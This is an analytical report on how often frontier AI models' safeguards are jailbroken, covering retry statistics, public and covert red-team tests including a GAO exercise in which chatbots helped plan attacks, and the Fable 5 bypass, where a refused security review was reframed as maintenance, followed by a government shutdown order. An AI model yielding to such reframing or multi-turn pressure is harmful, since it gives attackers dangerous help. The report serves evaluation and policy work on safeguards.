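Someone who needs only one dangerous answer does not need a universal jailbreak, so the relevant figure is the chance of success on each attempt. Gray Swan measures this for 54 models. Its chemical and biological tests include both single messages and longer conversations.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The next table applies this formula to Gray Swan's November figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

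| Model and domain | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 77% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 95% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 96% | 99.8% |

Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards are about four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra's to fail on a single attempt, but less than twice as likely to have failed at least once after 50 attempts. Cutting the failure rate from 5.7% to 1.4% does a lot to stop casual misuse, but on this calculation it only raises the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of bypassing the safeguards from about 12 to about 50.

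#### Why attempts are not independent

A real attacker's 50 attempts are not necessarily independent. Suppose that 1.4% of techniques always work on a model and the rest never do. The average success rate is 1.4%, but an attacker who repeats one technique 50 times still has only a 1.4% chance of succeeding. An attacker who tries 50 different techniques has about an even chance, and one who has already found a working technique succeeds every time. The formula gives the right answer only for the attacker who tries 50 different techniques.

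In Gray Swan's public contest from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models without knowing which model they were attacking. They succeeded 157,308 times, or on 2.8% of attempts. All of these successes came from 1,179 people, about a quarter of the participants, who averaged 133 each. If every attempt had had a 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and the average participant sent more than 1,200.

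Many of the others may have given up after a few messages. But the figures also suggest that a minority had the necessary skill and reused what worked. If so, a single success rate understates the danger from a skilled attacker and overstates it for an ordinary user.

The share of attempts that succeeded in breaking the model also varied by model, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 14%.

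#### Conversations can be weaker than single messages

An attacker can also use one message to prepare for the next. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with single messages and 24.68% of the time in conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.10% and 73.35%.

Conversations sometimes hinder the attacker. Against Amazon's Nova Lite, the success rate was almost 35 percentage points lower in conversations than with single messages. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models, so a model's result on single messages is a poor guide to its result in conversation. Turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, reduced the success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations by almost 45 points.

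In July 2026, Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) describes the results, which the Wall Street Journal had reported, and gives 88% as the highest success rate. Such information can range from a textbook fact to help with a step that stops most weapons projects, so a high success rate does not by itself show that the answers were dangerous.

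#### How bans change the calculation

The formula for retries assumes that the attacker can keep going, but a developer can close the account. Suppose, as an invented example, that the developer notices 5% of failed attempts and immediately bans the user. Each attempt then has one of three outcomes. It succeeds with probability *p*, it leads to a ban with probability 0.05 × (1 − *p*), or the attacker remains free to try again. The chance of succeeding before a ban is:

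*p* / (*p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*))

If 1.4% of attempts against a model succeed, an attacker has about a 22% chance of succeeding before their account is banned, however many attempts they are willing to make. If 5.7% succeed, the chance is about 55%. An attacker who opens a new account after each ban would need an average of 4.5 accounts against the first model and 1.8 against the second. The attempts become much more expensive if opening an account requires a phone number, a payment card or an identity document.

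Bans also make a low failure rate more valuable. The weaker model is less than twice as likely to fail as the stronger one when an attacker gets 50 attempts without bans, but about two and a half times as likely with bans. This benefit disappears if the developer reacts too late, and outsiders can only learn how quickly it reacts by testing a live service without warning the developer.

### The covert test of four chatbots

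The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, ran such a test in spring 2026. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the developers did not know about the test. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the consumer versions that GAO tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

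GAO randomly assigned two of the four chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two to an attack on the power grid. All four refused at first. The investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO published the results in November but did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

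The developers were slow to act against the investigators' accounts. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. One test per chatbot provides only anecdotal evidence about bans, but it suggests an attacker may have hours to work before anyone intervenes.

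GAO had outside experts check the plans and concluded they were largely viable. The experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. The plans contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and the wrong date for an event. The investigators did not test every instruction.

GAO's investigators assembled the attack plans themselves, using other sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the test, therefore overstated the chatbots' role when she said that a terrorist could now get a "concrete playbook" for a deadly attack in less than 12 hours. OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution from the rest, and Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had been more useful than an internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison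 would be useful but considered it outside the scope of its investigation.

GAO's test is good evidence that capable investigators can bypass a consumer chatbot's refusals within a day. It is much weaker evidence about restricted releases, because neither scenario involved biology, chemical weapons or hacking. The investigators therefore probably faced mainly refusal training, not the classifiers that developers had put the most effort into.

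OpenAI later sent the requests behind 325 of the responses to the newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. Nobody independent checked this result. The test was also easy to pass, because the investigators had adapted those requests to an older model and would have adapted them again to attack Astra.

### Why the results disagree

The tests differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

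| Test | Who attacked | Effort | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, up to October 2025 | Government specialists | As long as it took | A universal jailbreak | Minutes for one model, several hours for a later one |
| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | Software and one expert, through APIs | 1,500 fixed attacks on each model | Success on at least 75% of 72 requests in a domain | Hundreds against two models, none against two |
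| Gray Swan, November 2026 | 4,508 members of the public, who did not know which model they were attacking | 5.7 million messages | A single break | 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Cisco, July 2026 | Company researchers | Up to five turns | Information about biological weapons | Up to 88% |
| GAO, spring 2026 | Government investigators, in secret | Under 12 hours for each chatbot | Usable information for an attack plan | Four out of four |

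Someone arguing that safeguards are hopeless can cite the last two rows, and a developer defending them can cite the second. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or to compare them between models.

The results disagree partly because the tests were run at different times. A product name such as "Claude" or "ChatGPT" covers many models, and a developer can change the safeguards around a model without changing its name. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its refusal test change from one day to the next, and cites this as evidence that developers are modifying those safeguards. A jailbreak rate therefore needs a date as well as a model name. GAO's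 findings were at least five months old when it published them, and by then all four companies said they had strengthened their safeguards.

The definition of harm can reverse a ranking. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 the easiest of its four models to jailbreak. Less than five weeks after FAR.AI's announcement, xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) cited a test by the company LatchBio in which Grok 4.6 was the best at refusing disguised dangerous biology tasks while still completing routine work. xAI had an obvious reason to publicise the more flattering test. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different versions and FAR.AI had found no universal biology jailbreak even for Grok 4.5, whose poor overall result came from the other domains. LatchBio also gave models credit for being useful to biologists, whereas FAR.AI's test would have given a perfect score to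 a model that refused everything.

The tests also differ in whether qualified people checked the answers. GAO consulted experts on whether its plans would work. FAR.AI had specialists review half of its questions but not the models' answers, and it did not measure the answers' accuracy. A jailbroken model can give a detailed, confident answer that is wrong, and a test that looks only for detail would count it as a success. Timm and colleagues reply that recent research found jailbroken frontier models retain their abilities, so errors caused by the jailbreak are unlikely to change their comparison. That is reasonable for ranking models, but it doesn't show how much the answers would help a criminal.

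Some testers also profit from the problem they measure. Gray Swan privately tests models for AI developers and also sells them security for models in use, according to an investor's page from F4 Fund. Cisco sells security products too, and alarming results help to sell them. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it promotes its own minimum standard for safeguards and wants governments to use it in purchasing. These interests don't mean the results are wrong, and companies with a financial interest in security often have the best attackers.

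Most readers cannot check the evidence themselves, as they normally would with such conflicts, because these testers withhold it for good reasons. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and GAO withheld its prompts so that nobody could copy the attacks. FAR.AI offers an unredacted version of its technical report to governments, AI developers and established security researchers, so some outsiders can check the work without the jailbreaks being made public.

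## What happened when Amazon researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards?

Researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to find flaws in software, which its safeguards should have prevented. The US government reacted on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched the model, by barring foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Anthropic found that weaker models could find the same flaws, trained a new classifier to block the technique, and brought Fable 5 back on 1 July. The bypass was minor, judging by the public evidence. Most accounts of why the government reacted so strongly rely on unnamed sources.

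### Before the launch

Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. It also had outsiders attack the safeguards. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* gives the results Anthropic published in the system card.

| Who attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
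| Participants in a public bug bounty, which pays for reported flaws | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, and two that each worked on a specific task |
| Participants in a private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, against Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs, against Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of the safeguards | Five days | Exploited a flaw in Firefox, but found no universal jailbreak |
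| An unnamed partner, against the launch version | 30 publicly known techniques, with single messages | None worked |
| UK AI Security Institute, against the launch version | A few hours, then about two days in all | A jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, later extended to some multi-step work with tools |

The UK institute got furthest. Its jailbreak covered both finding and exploiting flaws, which made it fairly broad and real progress towards a universal one, but the institute never got the model to complete a long attack. It described its results as interim, from "a compressed testing window", and warned against using the time it took as a measure of how robust the safeguards were.

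The public bounty was less thorough than its 100,000 attempts suggest. They were made in 1,000 hours, or one every 36 seconds, so most were probably quick variations or generated by software. Outsiders had spent about three times as long testing Anthropic's prototype classifiers in early 2025.

Anthropic also built automated attackers, which could take up to 400 turns and go back a step whenever the safeguards blocked them. The attackers succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak of its production system on more realistic ones. When Anthropic ran the ExploitBench hacking test without trying to evade the classifiers, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model could do some work before a run was flagged.

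These results were good overall, but also indicated where the safeguards were weak. Anthropic described the two tasks that bounty participants unblocked as simpler and "more dual-use", and Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards with requests of the same kind.

### 9 June: the launch and a disputed jailbreak

Shortly after Fable 5 launched on 9 June, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it, which Anthropic disputes. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny reported using several AI agents to prompt the model and getting useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

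Anthropic replied that this method only got around the model's conversational refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, and left the separate classifiers working. It also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the published answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The first claim is plausible because Opus 4.8 may have produced those answers as the fallback model. Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards. SecurityWeek cites no independent check of either side's claims.

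Some evidence suggests that Anthropic rushed the launch. Axios noted how quickly the company had changed its mind about a public release. Chris Boehm of Zero Networks told SC Media that Anthropic wanted to be first to market with such a model, though he also credited it with finding a way to release one without being reckless. The best evidence is how little time the UK institute had for testing. But more testing would probably not have prevented the dispute that followed, because Anthropic already knew that people could find narrow jailbreaks and had warned of this at launch.

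### 11 June: Amazon's warning

Amazon was an unlikely source of trouble for Anthropic. It has invested $13 billion in the company since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It was also one of the first members of Project Glasswing.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Amazon's finding reached the government. Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing Fable 5 in the week of its launch, and the company promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day, and also stressed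 that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan this account of the calls, in which Amazon's role looks almost accidental. It is unclear why Amazon was running the tests, and Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House had requested them. Amazon said governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

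Amazon develops its own AI models, so it had some reason to welcome a rival's difficulties. But a ban on Anthropic's best model threatened Amazon's investment in the company and took a product away from Amazon's cloud customers. The security team could have reported what it found without any commercial motive.

The speed was more unusual. Security researchers normally report a flaw privately to the maker and allow time for a fix, often 90 days, before telling others. Jassy told officials no more than two days after the launch, when Anthropic had no fix. There is a good case for telling a government without waiting 90 days if a jailbreak gives everybody the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, but a cabinet secretary does not need to know within two days about one that gives them little. Without a shared severity scale, Jassy had no agreed way to tell Bessent which kind this was.

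### What the bypass yielded

Amazon's report was private, so the public descriptions come from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked for a review before the government acted. Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a plain request for a security review but helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary maintenance. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs.

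On the day of the directive, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentioned "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The test scripts that Moussouris describes may well be much the same as this demonstration exploit. To check a repair, a tester runs a script that triggered the flaw before and sees whether it still does. On a machine without the repair, an attacker can use the same script to confirm that the flaw is there and learn how to reach it.

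#### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. For the demonstration exploit, Anthropic tested eight models, and all of them could produce it:

- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
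- Kimi K2.7

Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model, so writing the exploit took no special ability, whatever it did. Anthropic had also said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. An attacker therefore did not need Fable 5 to get these particular results.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had good reason to want this result. The comparison still seems fair within its limits. Being shown the relevant code helped the weaker models, but Fable 5 was also shown it in Amazon's tests.

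More importantly, if a small model can exploit a flaw, testing the technique on that flaw cannot show whether it also gives access to abilities that only a stronger model has. That would require code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos-class models. This fairly describes Amazon's results, but Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. In principle, a model looking for flaws in order to repair them will search as well as it can.

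Mythos was alarming because it could find several flaws and combine them into a complete attack on its own. Kahn (2026) also notes in Fortune that, as Moussouris describes the bypass, Amazon's researchers did not unlock that ability, and people did part of the work by hand.

Anthropic classified the bypass as minor, or confined to the safety margin, which is probably right. Because it gave no capability gain, it would rate CJS-0 on the scale Anthropic later drafted. The UK institute's jailbreak looks more serious because it covered exploitation as well as discovery and worked for some steps of autonomous malicious activity. Anthropic had described that jailbreak in the system card on launch day, and no public account lists it as a reason for the order.

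### 12 June: an order about foreigners

On Friday 12 June, the administration demanded that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, either fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Herrera and Nolan report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. A source familiar with Anthropic told them that the government had not previously indicated that it considered Fable 5 a national security threat. In a series of calls, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things, but it did not persuade officials.

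At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. Both models were offline by 10 p.m. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump had approved the decision.

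Lutnick's order did not mention American users, but it shut them out too, for a combination of legal and practical reasons:

1. The Commerce Department used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to require a licence for exports. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, describes this as a licence requirement on the public distribution of an AI model.
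2. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. A French engineer in Chicago was therefore covered, and so were Anthropic's own foreign employees.
3. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A payment card or an address in Chicago does not establish that somebody is a US citizen.
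4. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic could not keep the models running while it built such a check.

Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests that developers and their customers now need to consider internal controls on the nationality of AI users.

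The order was poorly suited to the alleged danger. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed online for every American, including criminals, with the bypass still working. Foreign users such as Canadian hospitals would still have lost access. The order also covered Mythos 5, which has no cyber filter to bypass and which only vetted defenders could use. The administration may have chosen export controls simply because they were available and quick, but that would not make them suitable.

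Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He argued that Lutnick relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those that people use over the internet without receiving the model itself. The order also raised a free speech question, because US courts have treated published computer code as protected expression. No court ruled on these arguments before the government lifted the order.

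### The case for and against the order

The administration argued that a trusted partner of Anthropic had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that weekend that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved", and that it was up to Anthropic to do so.

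Officials had some grounds for alarm. Amazon, which has first-rate security staff, reported a way past the safeguards within about two days of Anthropic's announcement that they were good enough for a public release. Anthropic immediately replied that the finding did not matter. Officials who could not run the tests themselves had to decide whether to believe Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake.

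Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so the demand for a fix was unrealistic. It announced its new classifier more than two weeks later. Withdrawing the models was more realistic, since Anthropic took both offline within five hours of receiving the order. Amodei could have withdrawn them voluntarily and argued afterwards. That would have spared the company a legal order, but it would also have set a precedent that an official can get a product withdrawn with a phone call.

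Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said that withdrawing models for such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This seems correct, since researchers have found narrow jailbreaks in every leading model. Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no detailed explanation of the security concern, and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. It wanted the government's power to block unsafe releases to come from a statute, with a transparent procedure based on technical facts.

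#### The security experts

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that this was a bypass. In her view, repairing code and checking the repair is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders, and no developer can remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. She is well qualified to judge, having co-written the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She had earlier helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and technology exports, after loosely worded controls on "intrusion software" in 2013 accidentally covered defensive work.

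She is right about the value of the work, but Fable 5 had refused the direct request for a security review. If a safeguard blocks a task in one form and allows it in another, the researchers have bypassed it, whether or not the task should have been blocked. Amazon's researchers therefore found an inconsistency in the filter, which Anthropic could have removed by blocking more or allowing more.

On 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and other security professionals published an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Defense One (2026) counted more than 30 signatories at first, including people from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom. Kahn put the number at about 100 one day after publication. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". SC Media reports that they thought the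 jailbreak had enabled only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability.

The number of signatories is weaker evidence than it looks. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had. The others could speak with authority about what defenders need and what other models can do, but they relied on Anthropic and a reviewer Anthropic had chosen to tell them what the report contained.

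Some evidence against the order also suggests the wider risk is greater than the order implied. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model at a demonstration to infect a machine with ransomware. He concluded that governments should focus on making systems harder to attack. One could also conclude that the weaker models need better safeguards, which would fit Jassy's reported worry about the whole industry. Neither conclusion supports restricting only Anthropic's two newest models.

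### What rests on unnamed sources

Several explanations for the order have little to do with Amazon's report. They may be true, but the public cannot check them.

The most serious one involves China. Fortune cites reports that fears of unauthorised Chinese access contributed to the decision. Herrera and Nolan summarise a more specific account from the Washington Post. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

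A source close to Anthropic confirmed part of this account, saying that the government had asked the company several weeks earlier to cut off a global telecommunications firm and that Anthropic quickly did so. Other news reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied that there was any basis for linking it with China. None of this is public evidence that anyone in China used Mythos 5 or exploited the jailbreak. But the account, if true, would help explain why the order was about foreigners and included Mythos 5, neither of which makes much sense as a response to a bypass of Fable 5's filter.

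Anthropic and the administration already had a poor relationship. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models and labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. This dispute is on the public record, but whether it influenced the June order can only be inferred.

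Kahn reports that an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's choice of reviewer may also have contributed to the order. The administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and it did not help that Chris Krebs, a cybersecurity official Trump dismissed in his first term, vouched for her analysis. But she published the analysis only after the order, so Krebs's support probably came too late to be a cause.

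### From 14 June to 1 July: negotiation and return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press accounts at the time said officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. By Thursday 18 June, Politico had reported work on a deal to restore access and set up a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks.

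On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations, which GovConWire describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it lacks the cyber filter. This makes sense under a rule about who the users are, because Anthropic can check a short list of known American organisations far more easily than hundreds of millions of customers. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer.

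The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Lutnick credited coordination between Anthropic and the government. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic and the Commerce Department agreed to release the models with new safeguards against jailbreaks.

### The new classifier

Working with the government, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may still provide some information, but Anthropic believes it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

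The figure applies to one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a variation that someone designed after learning of the change. The first version of a technique is the easiest for developers to block.

Anthropic's own comparison also makes the repair look odd, because blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, which could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and write the demonstration exploit. A user asking about those vulnerabilities may therefore get much the same help as before. The classifier could still be useful on harder code, where Fable 5 might find something that Opus 4.8 would miss, but only if the technique could have given users access to Fable 5's stronger abilities. Anthropic's comparison didn't rule that out.

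Anthropic could block the technique only by also wrongly blocking more routine coding and debugging, the kind of harmless work Moussouris wanted to protect. She had predicted that no fix could work without weakening the model for defenders, and she was at least partly right. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained that the United States was still slowing down its defenders. She said the shutdown had inconvenienced Chinese developers, who train their models partly on the answers of American ones, but had not slowed them down. In July, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, with one exception that Anthropic says permits some work on vulnerabilities in source code.

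Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that its secretary had found inadequate. But Anthropic made the claim in an announcement about its return to the market and gave no test results, so it is weaker evidence than a statement published by CAISI would be.

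### Who decided, and on what authority

Political officials issued the order after hearing about the finding from a chief executive. CAISI had the staff to test the finding, and Anthropic says the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. No public account describes an independent technical assessment between Jassy's calls on Thursday and the order on Friday evening. One day is enough to run a known technique on several models, which is most of what Anthropic later did to show that the bypass was minor.

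Anthropic's judgement about severity held up, but the administration could not have known this in advance. A test by CAISI, with a temporary restriction if the result was alarming, would have given both sides better evidence than Anthropic's assurances. It would also have let the government hold other companies' models to the same standard.

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier and promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff working alongside the testers. It also agreed to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued arrangements nearly two years old, and some built on a 2 June executive order on AI security. Anthropic also set up a team to monitor its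 channels around the clock for reported jailbreaks.

These promises should make a repeat less likely, because officials will have tested the next model before anyone contacts them about it. The promises do not limit what the government can do. Anthropic asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, but the controls ended through negotiation with one company. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". The legal theory behind the order remained untested, so the Commerce Department could use it against another developer at equally short notice.

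## Which releases were delayed or narrowed, and was bypassing the reason?

Developers delayed, narrowed or withdrew several major releases between July 2025 and December 2026. Only the Fable 5 decision was a response to a known bypass. In the other cases, the developer feared what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards, the model had misbehaved, or the US government asked for a limit.

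### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI planned to release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in the week of 14 July 2025. On 11 July, Sam Altman postponed the release without giving a new date, saying the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He had already moved it from June to later in the summer, which he attributed to an unexpected research advance. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned July date.

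Altman pointed out that nobody can take weights back once they are public. Since retraining can undo a downloaded model's refusals, OpenAI trained a version before release to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its High thresholds. OpenAI therefore seems to have delayed the release out of concern about what the model could do once its safeguards were bypassed, though the main evidence for this motive is a short post by Altman.

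### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The US government took on a role in release decisions on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the order published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things:

- **A classified test of hacking ability.** A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.
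- **A voluntary framework for developers.** A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it early.

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, so officials would see it before almost anyone else outside the company. The order does not cover biology or chemistry, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval.

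The administration had considered stricter drafts of the order. One gave the government 90 days instead of 30, and an early, unsigned one would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the 30-day limit as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. It also says the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that an administration could use such powers against companies it is in conflict with.

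The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements. These agreements are voluntary too, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says they also cover biological and chemical risks.

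On the day of the order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. The Decoder suspects OpenAI was motivated by both real concern and self-interest, because large companies can afford such reviews more easily than small ones, and they could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

### GPT-5.6: an open launch that became a preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026, but instead gave a preview to about 20 companies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which Altman called the change "bad news" and attributed it to a government request. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days late.

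Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed the request in its announcement, but Axios identified the offices through an unnamed source.

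The same source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's tests partly support the comparison. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, matched Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench hacking test while writing about a third as much text. But in OpenAI's tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks for an exploit without producing a complete one on its own, so OpenAI rated it below Critical.

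#### How the government chose the customers

OpenAI sent the government names, and officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* adds that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer. The company had already been showing the model to officials for about a month, the same length as the review period in the executive order.

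The executive order gave officials little basis for this request. They had not yet built the classified test, so they could not formally determine whether GPT-5.6 was a covered frontier model. Developers may work with the government to choose early partners, but the order contains nothing about limiting how many customers a developer can have. Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Fable 5, spoke to Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

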